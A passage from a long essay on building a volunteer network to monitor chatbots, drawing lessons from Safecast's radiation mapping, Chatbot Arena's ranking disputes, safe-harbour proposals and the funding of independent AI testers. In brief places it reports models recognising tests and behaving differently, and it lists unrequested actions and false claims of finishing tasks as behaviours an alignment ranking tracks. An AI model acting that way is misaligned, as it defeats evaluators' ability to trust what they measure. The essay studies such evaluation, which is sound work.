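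Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025. Abraham and Bucknall note that press reports listed benchmarking among the company's concerns. But Anthropic said at the time that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the case is weaker evidence of a threat to independent testers.

Usage policies, which list what people may not ask a model to do, are probably a greater risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these policies also forbid much safety research, because researchers have to request harmful material to find out whether a model will provide it. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted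 pictures. Each suspension cost the artist money, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses to prevent new accounts.

Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how common or how justified the suspensions were. They also thought OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence came from people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred from starting.

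The 40 ordinary questions from the patients' group look like normal use, but company filters are designed to flag its separate questions, such as how to obtain opioids without a prescription. A volunteer who asks those every month could lose an account that also holds years of personal conversations. The group should ask few of them, and only from accounts that nobody minds losing.

Automation can also violate a provider's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output automatically, which seems to cover a browser extension that runs the prompts by itself but not a person who pastes them in.

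### Why companies restrict testing

The most obvious reason for a company to restrict access is to prevent abuse. A researcher who asks for instructions to make a weapon sends the same words as someone who intends to make one, so the company can't tell them apart by the request.

Companies also want to stop competitors from using a model's answers to train copies of it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A volunteer who asks 40 questions five times a month would pass that average in the fourth month, and a hundred volunteers who send identical questions on the same day might look like a coordinated attack. It would help if the network published a description of its project that an engineer investigating the accounts could find.

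The third reason is privacy. Companies have a duty to protect their users' data, and a tool that copies what appears on a screen may copy other people's data too. Companies can make this argument sincerely even when it also serves their interests, as two disputes over social media showed.

### Facebook's disputes with volunteer projects

The Ad Observatory at New York University collected political advertisements from Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each one. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. It argued that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied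 publicly that the settlement did not prevent research in the public interest.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed its extension, and the first results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and European privacy law. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and closed the project in July. Facebook denied having threatened to sue. AlgorithmWatch didn't think it could afford a court case, so no court decided whether the project had broken the terms or the law.

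An AI monitoring network that records only the replies to its own prompts raises fewer privacy concerns than social media monitoring, because those replies contain no other user's posts. But chatbot answers are harder to observe. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can see many social media posts without an account, while only the user who asked can see a chatbot's answer.

### Safe harbours and reporting schemes

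Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. The legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue good-faith researchers under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. The technical one would commit the company to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if it did.

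Most importantly, the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in their existing promises. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets access. They argued that criminals would gain nothing, because anyone who broke the law or the rules would lose the protection. A company's promise also can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

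More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea, but companies have adopted only parts of it. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording somewhat ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

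In January HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms and to support researchers who face third-party claims. The standard is voluntary, applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls, and is available to HackerOne's customers. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the standard. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research on their systems.

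Companies also pay people to report flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public scheme for safety problems in March. It covers cases such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, but the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. It excludes general ways of bypassing the content rules if they cause no demonstrable harm. OpenAI's separate scheme for biological risks accepts only selected applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

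These schemes seem useful for what they cover, but a monthly refusal rate isn't a flaw an engineer can fix. Volunteers also need to be able to publish results the company dislikes. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish a vulnerability but asks them to coordinate the timing. That request is reasonable for a security hole, but much less so for a report that a chatbot has started refusing more medical questions.

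Some companies help with costs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gives researchers about $1,000 in API credits, enough to pay for years of the cheaper change tests. Anthropic's standard usage policies still apply, so researchers who receive credits can still be suspended. The institute found no comparable support at Meta or DeepSeek.

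### Access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data, so their access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request internal data through a national regulator to study risks to society. A separate provision covers data already public on the platform, and researchers from non-profit associations can also use that provision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

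Chatbots fit this law awkwardly, which legislators drafted before ChatGPT existed. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well over the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate it. Designation would not automatically help volunteers much, because the right to public data covers what anybody can see on a platform, and a chatbot's replies are private. Researchers could ask for internal records, such as how often the service refuses certain requests, but they would then have to rely on the company's own measurements.

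According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for serious risks. Companies are exempt if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find suitable evaluators. The evaluators get deep access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and must follow strict confidentiality rules. This will probably produce better safety testing, but by a few specialists rather than by members of the public, such as a patients' group using an ordinary chatbot account.

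Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. This would fit a volunteer network better than the other proposals. For now, volunteers depend mostly on companies tolerating them.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Access to AI models doesn't guarantee trustworthy measurements, as Chatbot Arena, the largest public experiment in measuring them, has shown. This voting leaderboard, later renamed LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

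Counting wins would be unfair to a model that had mostly faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score R and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of its contests with B, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%. Two models that were never matched directly can still be compared through shared opponents. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs and enough contests link all the models.

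Visitors write their own questions, so companies have no fixed list to study, and hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a favourite brand. But the votes measure preference, and people may prefer a charming answer to a correct one.

### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The companies saw the scores privately and could choose which version to release, much as a landowner could have 27 spots measured for radiation in private and publish only the lowest reading.

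Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If N versions have the same true score and each measurement has a standard error of σ, the highest of the N scores will on average be above the true one by

- 0.56σ for 2 versions
- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- about 2σ for 27 versions.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. That margin corresponds to a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 21 points by luck. When they entered two different versions of a model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

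LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. That is correct, since a 17-point difference is only slightly more than one standard error for two such scores. But a company that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. LMArena also pointed out that the advantage from a lucky score shrinks as new votes arrive, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It was right to object to the larger figures in the paper's simulation, which depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

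New votes can't remove the advantage a company gets from picking the version that voters happen to like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find better models. The Decoder reports that LMArena called it positive if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Whether it is positive depends on which qualities voters prefer and on whether the public gets the same model that voters tested.

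In April 2025, a conversational variant of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had not released to the public reached second place on LMArena. The public version later entered the ranking at about 32nd place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes users who were puzzled that the model they had didn't seem that good. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

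The second complaint was about data. Companies that run their own models receive every question visitors put to those models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests. The figures differ largely because Singh and colleagues put models with published weights but other restrictions in a separate group, with 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%.

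In a training experiment, a model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, and one trained on a mix with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. So the experiment shows that training on similar questions helps, but it doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and begun the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models unusually rarely. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Neither side was neutral, but some of the contest data was public, so they could argue about percentages rather than motives.

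### What Arena changed

LMArena accepted some of the criticism and promised changes. The table compares the study's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives companies the scores of unreleased models privately |
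| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test multiple versions, subject to capacity |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more often where their scores are least certain | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also introduced rules that would have caught the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Pre-release scores stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

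These improvements leave the main complaint unresolved. Arena's first reply had emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and Willison found that reply disappointing. The rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the company can still see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

A volunteer network can avoid this problem more easily than Arena can, because it doesn't need to test unreleased models. It should test only what the public can use, refuse requests for private previews, and publish every completed run. If it ever tests a model privately for a company, it should publish the number of attempts along with the result.

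### When a test becomes recognisable

People can also cast dishonest votes. Many models next to each other on a leaderboard are only a few points apart, so a modest number of false votes might change their order. A network that sends fixed prompts and scores the replies by a written rule doesn't rely on votes, but someone could still submit made-up replies.

Models sometimes detect tests too. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. Arena warned in the announcement of its latest funding round that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that Arena has introduced an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked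 for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

An elaborate scenario about a rogue AI is much easier for a model to recognise as a test than a question about whether two medicines interact. A network that asks everyday questions is therefore less likely to be misled by a model that behaves differently when tested. The greater risk is that the company could find the network's published questions and adjust the model or a filter to handle them well. This could also happen by accident if the questions and discussions of them end up in the next model's training data.

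### Ordinary accounts

Volunteers' own accounts are the best protection against special treatment, for the same reason that ordinary roads were the best place to test Volkswagen's cars. The network shouldn't publish a list of its members' accounts or give one to the companies.

This conflicts with some of the proposed protections. Under the plan by Longpre and colleagues, a university could give researchers access through its own API keys. The researchers would be safe from suspension, but the company could trace all use to the university and would know who was testing.

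A network could use both kinds of access and compare them by having members send the same questions from a declared research account and from ordinary accounts with identical settings. If the model refused 10% of the questions from the declared account and 20% from the others, about 200 independent questions on each side would usually be enough to detect the difference. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as different age settings, but the company would have to provide it. However, a company could still recognise the questions by their wording, whichever account sent them.

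### Secret questions and public data

Monitors can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests and giving qualified outsiders non-public prompts, though they expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The patients' group might write 100 questions, publish 50 chosen at random and keep the rest private. If the company tuned its chatbot to the public questions, refusals would fall for those questions but stay the same for the private ones. With 50 questions in each half, the group could reliably detect only a large gap, such as refusal rates of 10% and 32%.

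Replacing ten of the 100 questions each month would leave 90 for a direct comparison with the month before. But once somebody sends a question, the company has it in its logs, and an engineer could look for the test questions by searching for unusual ones that many accounts repeat. Using each question only once would keep it secret until it was sent, but wouldn't allow anyone to measure change over time.

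Secrecy also removes much of what made Safecast credible, which was that critics could check its data. If Chen and colleagues had kept their prompts private in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have noticed that all 500 numbers in them were prime. A company accused on the basis of secret questions could fairly reply that the questions might be absurd.

One compromise is to publish a hash of the questions first and the questions themselves later. The hash acts as a sealed envelope, because it fixes the wording of the questions without revealing them. The procedure could work like this:

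1. The group adds a long random code to each question, so that nobody can identify it by hashing likely guesses.
2. It calculates a hash for each question with its code and publishes all the hashes with a date.
3. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. When it retires a question, perhaps after six months, it publishes the question, the code and every reply. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

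Hashing each question separately lets the group reveal ten retired questions without exposing the other 90. The procedure proves that nobody rewrote the questions after seeing the answers, but not that the group chose them fairly. The group could prepare 27 sets, run them all and reveal only the one that made a company look worst, which is the Arena problem in reverse. It should therefore announce its schedule in advance and eventually reveal every question it hashed.

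The delay also means that the public would have to trust a result it can't fully check for six months. The group could reduce this problem by immediately giving the complete set of questions to a university team that has no ties to the company and agrees to keep it private. If the group reports a serious change, it could also show the company some of the questions it used to detect the change and retire those early.

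Digital signatures similarly protect the replies. The program on a volunteer's computer can sign each record with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it. This doesn't prove that the reply was genuine, because a dishonest volunteer can sign an invented one. A company could solve this by signing its answers, which would let volunteers prove what the service had replied. Without that, the best check is for several volunteers who don't know each other to ask the same question on the same day.

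## Staying independent, funded and trusted for years

A monitoring network with good instruments and honest volunteers can still fail if people come to think it has taken a side, or if the only person who can repair its server leaves. Safecast has survived, but with more difficulty than one would guess from its totals. Nuclear experts and anti-nuclear activists have both been suspicious of it, and its public map went without new readings for about two and a half years.

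### How officials came to use Safecast's data

Abe's *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11* quotes Safecast's early promise not to "work with any government or government agency directly", made so that politics wouldn't influence it. The promise lasted about a year and a half. In September 2012 Safecast announced that Fukushima Prefecture had adopted some of its readings for a map of radiation around the world, and in 2013 it surveyed Koriyama with the city government and the post office.

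In February 2014 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, invited Safecast to a meeting of more than 200 experts in Vienna. In a diary of the visit, Safecast (2014) admitted that its members had argued about whether to go. They feared that attending would make the agency look open-minded without changing anything, and that supporters would think Safecast had compromised its independence.

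Nine people spoke in Safecast's session, but eight of the ten questions were for Safecast. Delegates from several countries doubted that it should publish so much data from equipment nobody had officially certified. Astrid Liland, a delegate from Norway, replied that the doubters were missing the whole picture and would be lucky to find such people after an accident in their own countries. This is Safecast's own account, which may overstate its victory.

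The meeting's chairperson, Sigurður Magnússon, addressed this in his summary, published as the IAEA's *International Experts Meeting “Radiation Protection after the Fukushima Daiichi Accident”*. He wrote that volunteers' data can increase confidence in official information, but that volunteer groups lose effectiveness and credibility if people see them "work too closely with the authorities". Officials who want volunteers to reassure the public therefore have to leave them free to publish embarrassing findings. Tony Colgan, who had invited Safecast to Vienna, seems to have understood this. He said he had told the Japanese ambassador not to bring Safecast into her government's projects, because that would ruin the group.

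The UN's scientific committee on radiation listed Safecast's readings among the datasets it used to assess the accident. One of its officials, Malcolm Crick, told the group in Vienna that the committee had found the readings useful for cross-checking official data. This is probably the best kind of recognition for a volunteer network, because the committee could use the readings without giving Safecast money or a say in its work.

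Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had more to lose from independent measurements. In summer 2017 Azby Brown of Safecast told two TEPCO employees at a conference that their presentation was poor and that the company should be more transparent. That December TEPCO invited a busload of Safecast members into the plant with ten bGeigies, knowing that they would publish the readings. Safecast had measured there before, but mostly when its lead engineer accompanied media crews as a technical adviser. Bonner later wrote that the group knew TEPCO had invited them for publicity. Safecast hoped to install its own sensors beside the company's, which would be a much better check than a guided tour.

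An AI company might make a similar offer to a monitoring network, such as a visit or a joint test. The volunteers could accept if they were free to publish everything, including the terms of the invitation, and to keep criticising the company, as Bonner did in his report on the visit.

In January 2026 Ukraine certified Safecast's newest fixed sensor, the Radnote, for official use. Safecast (2026) described this as the first time official bodies had accepted an independent radiation sensor system for monitoring public health hazards. Its Ukrainian partner, SaveDnipro, had 69 of the sensors in place and another 14 on their way. The certificate answers the objection about equipment that delegates raised in Vienna. It also lets the volunteers share readings through official warning channels, so they will have to avoid becoming dependent on the authorities that run those channels.

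Many specialists remained unconvinced. Nine years after the accident, Michiel Van Oudheusden, a social scientist who works with citizen groups and nuclear institutions, described their reasons in Discover's *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima*. Some thought the public didn't understand the science well enough to make good decisions, and others suspected anti-nuclear motives. Experts also dismissed the data as unreliable because volunteers produced so much of it so quickly. The comparisons with government surveys support some of this caution, since volunteers' readings were often far too low. But the readings tracked the decline in radiation fairly well, so the comparisons don't justify ignoring them.

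Anti-nuclear activists, meanwhile, accused Safecast of a hidden pro-nuclear agenda when its readings contradicted their claims. Criticism from both sides suggests that Safecast published results regardless of whom they would please, though it doesn't prove that the group was neutral.

### Can a measurement be neutral?

Safecast has said that it is neither for nor against nuclear power but "pro data", and that "data is apolitical". There are good practical reasons not to take a side on nuclear power. The Japanese word for citizen, *shimin*, makes many people think of left-wing protest, so most local measuring groups avoid calling their work citizen science. In 2018 a member of a laboratory in Nagoya told a researcher that its network had agreed not to say it opposed the government, because saying so would make fewer people feel able to join. Instead, members would measure accurately and let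 the truth "shine through". But when there was a protest, everyone from the Nagoya laboratory went.

Neutrality also widens the audience. Someone who wants to move home and someone who wants to close every reactor can both use the same reading, and Safecast avoids telling either of them what is safe. Bonner says this approach lets the group talk to a much wider range of people, including TEPCO, than most organisations can.

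Abe objects to the claim that data is apolitical. Besides publishing raw readings, Safecast processes them and sorts them into six colours on a map, and whoever sets the boundaries between colours helps decide which streets look alarming. Fukushima Prefecture's world map used the same data but showed a single reading for Los Angeles, where Safecast's map showed many. Safecast's website has also carried opinions. One volunteer in Chiba argued there that the accident's effects on residents' mental health were, at least for now, more significant than its physical effects. Magnússon made a similar point in his summary, and it may well be right, but radiation readings can't establish it.

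Abe's criticism seems correct, and it applies more strongly to AI. A network that counts refusals of medical questions, but not dangerous answers, will mostly produce evidence that chatbots are too cautious, and counting only dangerous answers will have the opposite effect. Publishing raw replies doesn't fix this, because the bias is in the questions. Volunteers can reduce it by measuring both kinds of failure and by inviting people who disagree about AI to help write the questions. Publishing every completed test also helps, and outsiders can verify this more easily than a claim to be apolitical.

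The sociologist Aya Hirata Kimura asked why so many people chose to measure. Her book is about the mothers who tested food after the accident, and its title refers to "radiation brain", an insult for people supposedly made irrational by their worry about contamination. According to The Japan Times' *Radiation Brain Moms and Citizen Scientists* (2017), a review of the book, Kimura accepts that the government may have been right that the risk from food was limited, but considers the mothers' scepticism rational. She argues that social constraints led many of them to measure instead of openly criticising the government and industry. *Radiation Brain Moms and Citizen Scientists*, a review in an academic journal, similarly describes testing food as an alternative to "oppositional politics".

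So a group may have to stay neutral partly in order to be heard. A mother with a food monitor could show that a mushroom was over the legal limit, but the monitor couldn't help her argue that the limit was too high or that TEPCO should pay for her family to move. Patients who measure a chatbot's refusals may likewise find that they really object to a clinic replacing its telephone line with the chatbot. They would need to make that complaint separately, and a strictly neutral network might discourage them from making it at all.

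### Who ought to be measuring

The anthropologist Maxime Polleri, who did fieldwork in Fukushima from 2015 to 2017, saw how useful residents' measurements could be. Farmers in the village of Iitate measured radiation behind their houses and in their rice fields, which the official monitoring posts and village averages didn't cover. They learned, for instance, that fallout trapped in nearby woods could raise the radiation level inside a home.

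But Polleri also warns, in Sapiens' *Being Clear-Eyed About Citizen Science in the Age of COVID-19*, that governments and polluters can exploit this work. If residents measure well, officials can cut back their own monitoring. Residents then have to buy the instruments, interpret the results and take the blame if they miss something, even though they didn't cause the contamination. Communities that can't afford instruments get nothing. His main example is a plan by Japan's nuclear regulator to remove 80% of its monitoring posts in Fukushima, which he attributes partly to citizens' networks doing the job well.

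The regulator had dropped its plan in May 2019 after residents and local councils objected, which weakens the example. Volunteers also did not accept the role of substitute. When the government announced in February 2016 that it would move 3,000 of its roughly 3,700 posts closer to the plant, Safecast called this extremely unwise and pointed out that it would make long-term comparisons at the old sites impossible. The danger Polleri describes is still real, since a budget office needs only a plausible excuse to make cuts.

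Polleri also makes a broader argument about what he calls "conflictual collaboration". People start measuring to resist the official account, but over time their skills and instruments help residents live in contaminated places, which supports the government's message that life there is returning to normal. Some parents rejected this outcome and moved away, arguing that it was unethical to make children responsible for their own protection. Others badly wanted to go home, and the same measurements helped them do it. These families would disagree about whether the volunteers were serving the state or their neighbours.

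An AI company could similarly cite a volunteer monitoring network as a reason to do less testing after release. The burden on most users would be lighter because they can switch chatbots more easily than a farmer can leave Iitate, but this is little help to people whose employer or health service chose the chatbot for them. The network could state in each report which tests the company should be running itself, and refuse to let the company list the volunteers' work as part of its safety procedures.

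Another criticism is that citizen monitoring can be hard to expand. For *Nonscalability of 'citizen science' in post-Fukushima Japan*, Kenens, Van Oudheusden and colleagues (2021) interviewed members of local measuring groups and borrowed the anthropologist Anna Tsing's idea of nonscalability. A project is nonscalable if it can't grow without changing its basic design. Many of the Japanese groups were nonscalable because they had formed around particular local worries and relationships. The laboratory in Iwaki opened a medical clinic when residents asked for one, and a group in Aizu Wakamatsu found two doctors willing to volunteer. One member of a group in Fukushima city thought a single large organisation would be impossible, since people disagreed about what the main problem was.

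Safecast could grow because it asked everyone to do the same simple thing, but this meant giving up a good deal, including food testing and medical advice. An AI network might avoid part of this trade-off by sharing its software, scoring methods and archive while letting local groups choose the questions. The patients' group would write its medical questions, and a tenants' association could write questions about evictions. Refusal rates wouldn't be comparable between groups, but each group could track the rate for its own questions over time.

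### Safecast's money and its map

Volunteers pay for most of Safecast's mobile measurements. They buy their own petrol and their own meters, which cost several hundred dollars. So no funder can cancel the readings, but the expense limits who can take part.

The shared parts need funding from elsewhere. Safecast's main backers have included the Knight and Shuttleworth foundations and the Momoko Ito Foundation, a non-profit through which it first applied for grants. One early member told Abe that someone at the Momoko Ito Foundation had a lot of experience writing applications, which helped win the Knight grant. Bonner doubts that the group could have carried out its plans without the support of Ray Ozzie and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and few patients' groups have contacts like these.

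Small donations have brought in much less. On the crowdfunding site GlobalGiving, Safecast's *Japan Radiation Monitoring* appeal raised $10,785 from 86 donors, an average of $125, and has no monthly donors. Bonner (2018), in *Where we are now, and where we are headed*, told donors that the campaign had ended some time earlier, although Safecast itself was still very active. The site now lists the project as retired.

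Corporate sponsorship helped Safecast build a large sensor network quickly, but the network didn't last. In 2011 the telecoms company SoftBank paid for fixed sensors called NetRad, which Safecast and Keio University installed in SoftBank shops. By 2012 there were 300, and Yahoo displayed the readings on its website. Later, new shop staff were less willing or able to let volunteers in for repairs. Yahoo took the site down without warning in about 2014, and by 2016 relatively few of the sensors still worked. The lessons Safecast drew were to get clear agreements on access, to avoid large bureaucratic partners, and never to depend on somebody else to host the data.

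Equipment has also failed to spread as planned. Safecast no longer makes the original Solarcast because of "several deployment complications", according to its *Solarcast* page. Existing units still work, and a smaller model has replaced the original.

The long failure of the public map, described earlier, is the most instructive for an AI network because it had nothing to do with radiation, officials or sponsors. In October 2024, *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* reported that the map was not active. A year later, Rob Oudendijk told McCormick that the old design needed a lot of computing time and that he was building something easier to maintain.

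Five students from Minerva University helped Safecast in early 2026 and found that the software other programs use to read its data had become hard to maintain. One of them reorganised it and added documentation. Safecast's *Casting New Light on Radiation Data* names three Safecast members who worked with the students: Oudendijk, Brown and Kelsie Stewart. Many more people volunteer for Safecast, but it is worrying if only a handful understand the system that everyone else relies on. The full dataset is just 27 gigabytes, so anyone can keep a copy on a cheap memory stick, and such copies may protect the data better than any grant.

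The replacement map has an AI assistant that answers questions about the readings, and Safecast advises users to consult official sources for critical safety decisions. That is sensible for AI-generated answers, but odd given that Safecast began because people couldn't rely on official sources. Safecast's home page lists 5,000 volunteers, 102 countries and 66,000 new measurements a day, though the figures are undated. That daily rate equals about 24 million measurements a year, close to the 25 million added in 2022, so volunteers seem to have kept measuring even when their surveys didn't appear on the map.

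### Fifteen years of measuring in Odaka

Tomoko Kobayashi runs an inn in Odaka, a town in Fukushima that the government evacuated after the accident. She and her husband began measuring radiation in 2012, while the town was still off-limits, and she surveyed the inn before reopening it in 2016. Only about a third of the town's 13,000 people have returned.

Twice a year, Kobayashi and her colleagues spend two weeks measuring radiation in the air at hundreds of places and turn the results into coloured maps. They also have a laboratory that tests local food. Yukio Shirahige, a 76-year-old former radiation worker at the plant, runs the tests and recently found wild boar meat at more than 100 times the legal limit. He told the Associated Press that people who measure radiation face growing pressure to stay silent as the government promotes Fukushima's recovery (*Fukushima residents still track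 radiation 15 years after disaster*, 2026).

University researchers have given Shirahige equipment and support, so the group isn't entirely self-sufficient. But it has lasted because its members need the results themselves. Kobayashi, for example, has to know what she can serve her guests. Surveying twice a year is also realistic for people with other work, and regular surveys of the same places show a trend more clearly than surveys done only after news stories.

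Few users have as strong a reason to watch an AI model. People who rely on a chatbot for something important, such as patients, translators or teachers, are more likely to keep testing it than people who are just curious about AI. A network could follow Odaka's example by holding two large testing weeks a year and automating the cheap daily checks in between.

### A members' laboratory and a state-backed platform

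In France, two organisations have tried other ways to pay for independent radiation measurement. CRIIRAD, the Commission for Independent Research and Information on Radioactivity, began in 1986 after French officials played down the fallout from Chernobyl. Its professional laboratory in Valence has a certificate of technical qualification from the health ministry. CRIIRAD pays for its work with members' subscriptions and fees for studies, of which it has done more than a thousand.

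No single funder can easily close such a laboratory, and paid staff can maintain standards that volunteers find difficult. But its independence has limits, because a client who commissions a study may hope for a particular result, and members who joined because they distrusted the nuclear industry may not welcome good news about it. CRIIRAD also has to keep finding members long after the accident that led to its founding.

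OpenRadiation, which launched in 2017, relies on an institution instead. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, set it up together with two educational associations and a workshop at Sorbonne University. Volunteers connect a small sensor to a phone and publish their readings on a shared map, and the institute's physicists provide the expertise. In January 2025 the French government merged IRSN with the nuclear safety authority, which regulates the country's reactors. The merger did not change how the sensors work, but it gives sceptics more reason to wonder how readily the platform would publicise a reading that embarrassed the regulator.

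### Who pays the professional AI testers

Several organisations already test AI models full-time. Each has tried to stay independent of the companies whose models it tests, but still depends on them for something.

METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Donors fund it, including the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists who committed about $17 million in 2024. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and credits to run them. It also needs the companies' cooperation for its most sensitive work. In August 2025, OpenAI gave METR confidential information about GPT-5, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said its other reports did not require such approval.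 That is about the best a tester can do after accepting such a condition, because it lets readers decide how much to discount the findings.

Epoch AI, a research institute that depends mainly on philanthropic grants, published a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that the company couldn't see.

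There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test. But OpenAI had used more computing power, and the tests differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show cheating. Epoch still gave people a reason to suspect it by keeping its funder secret instead of naming it on the first day.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' quality, speed and price, earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, so some of its customers are companies it ranks. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay for a better result on the public site, and that they also run tests from accounts that don't carry the company's name. Arena, which runs the leaderboard described in an earlier section, also sells evaluation services to AI developers.

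| Organisation | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safecast | Volunteers, foundations and donors | A few people who maintain its software |
| CRIIRAD | Members and clients | A steady supply of both |
| OpenRadiation | Mainly a state institution | The institution's continued support |
| METR | Donors | Companies' cooperation for its deepest tests |
| Epoch AI | Mainly foundations, with some company contracts | Funders and contract terms |
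| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and clients, including AI companies | Customers it also ranks |

### Are volunteers still needed?

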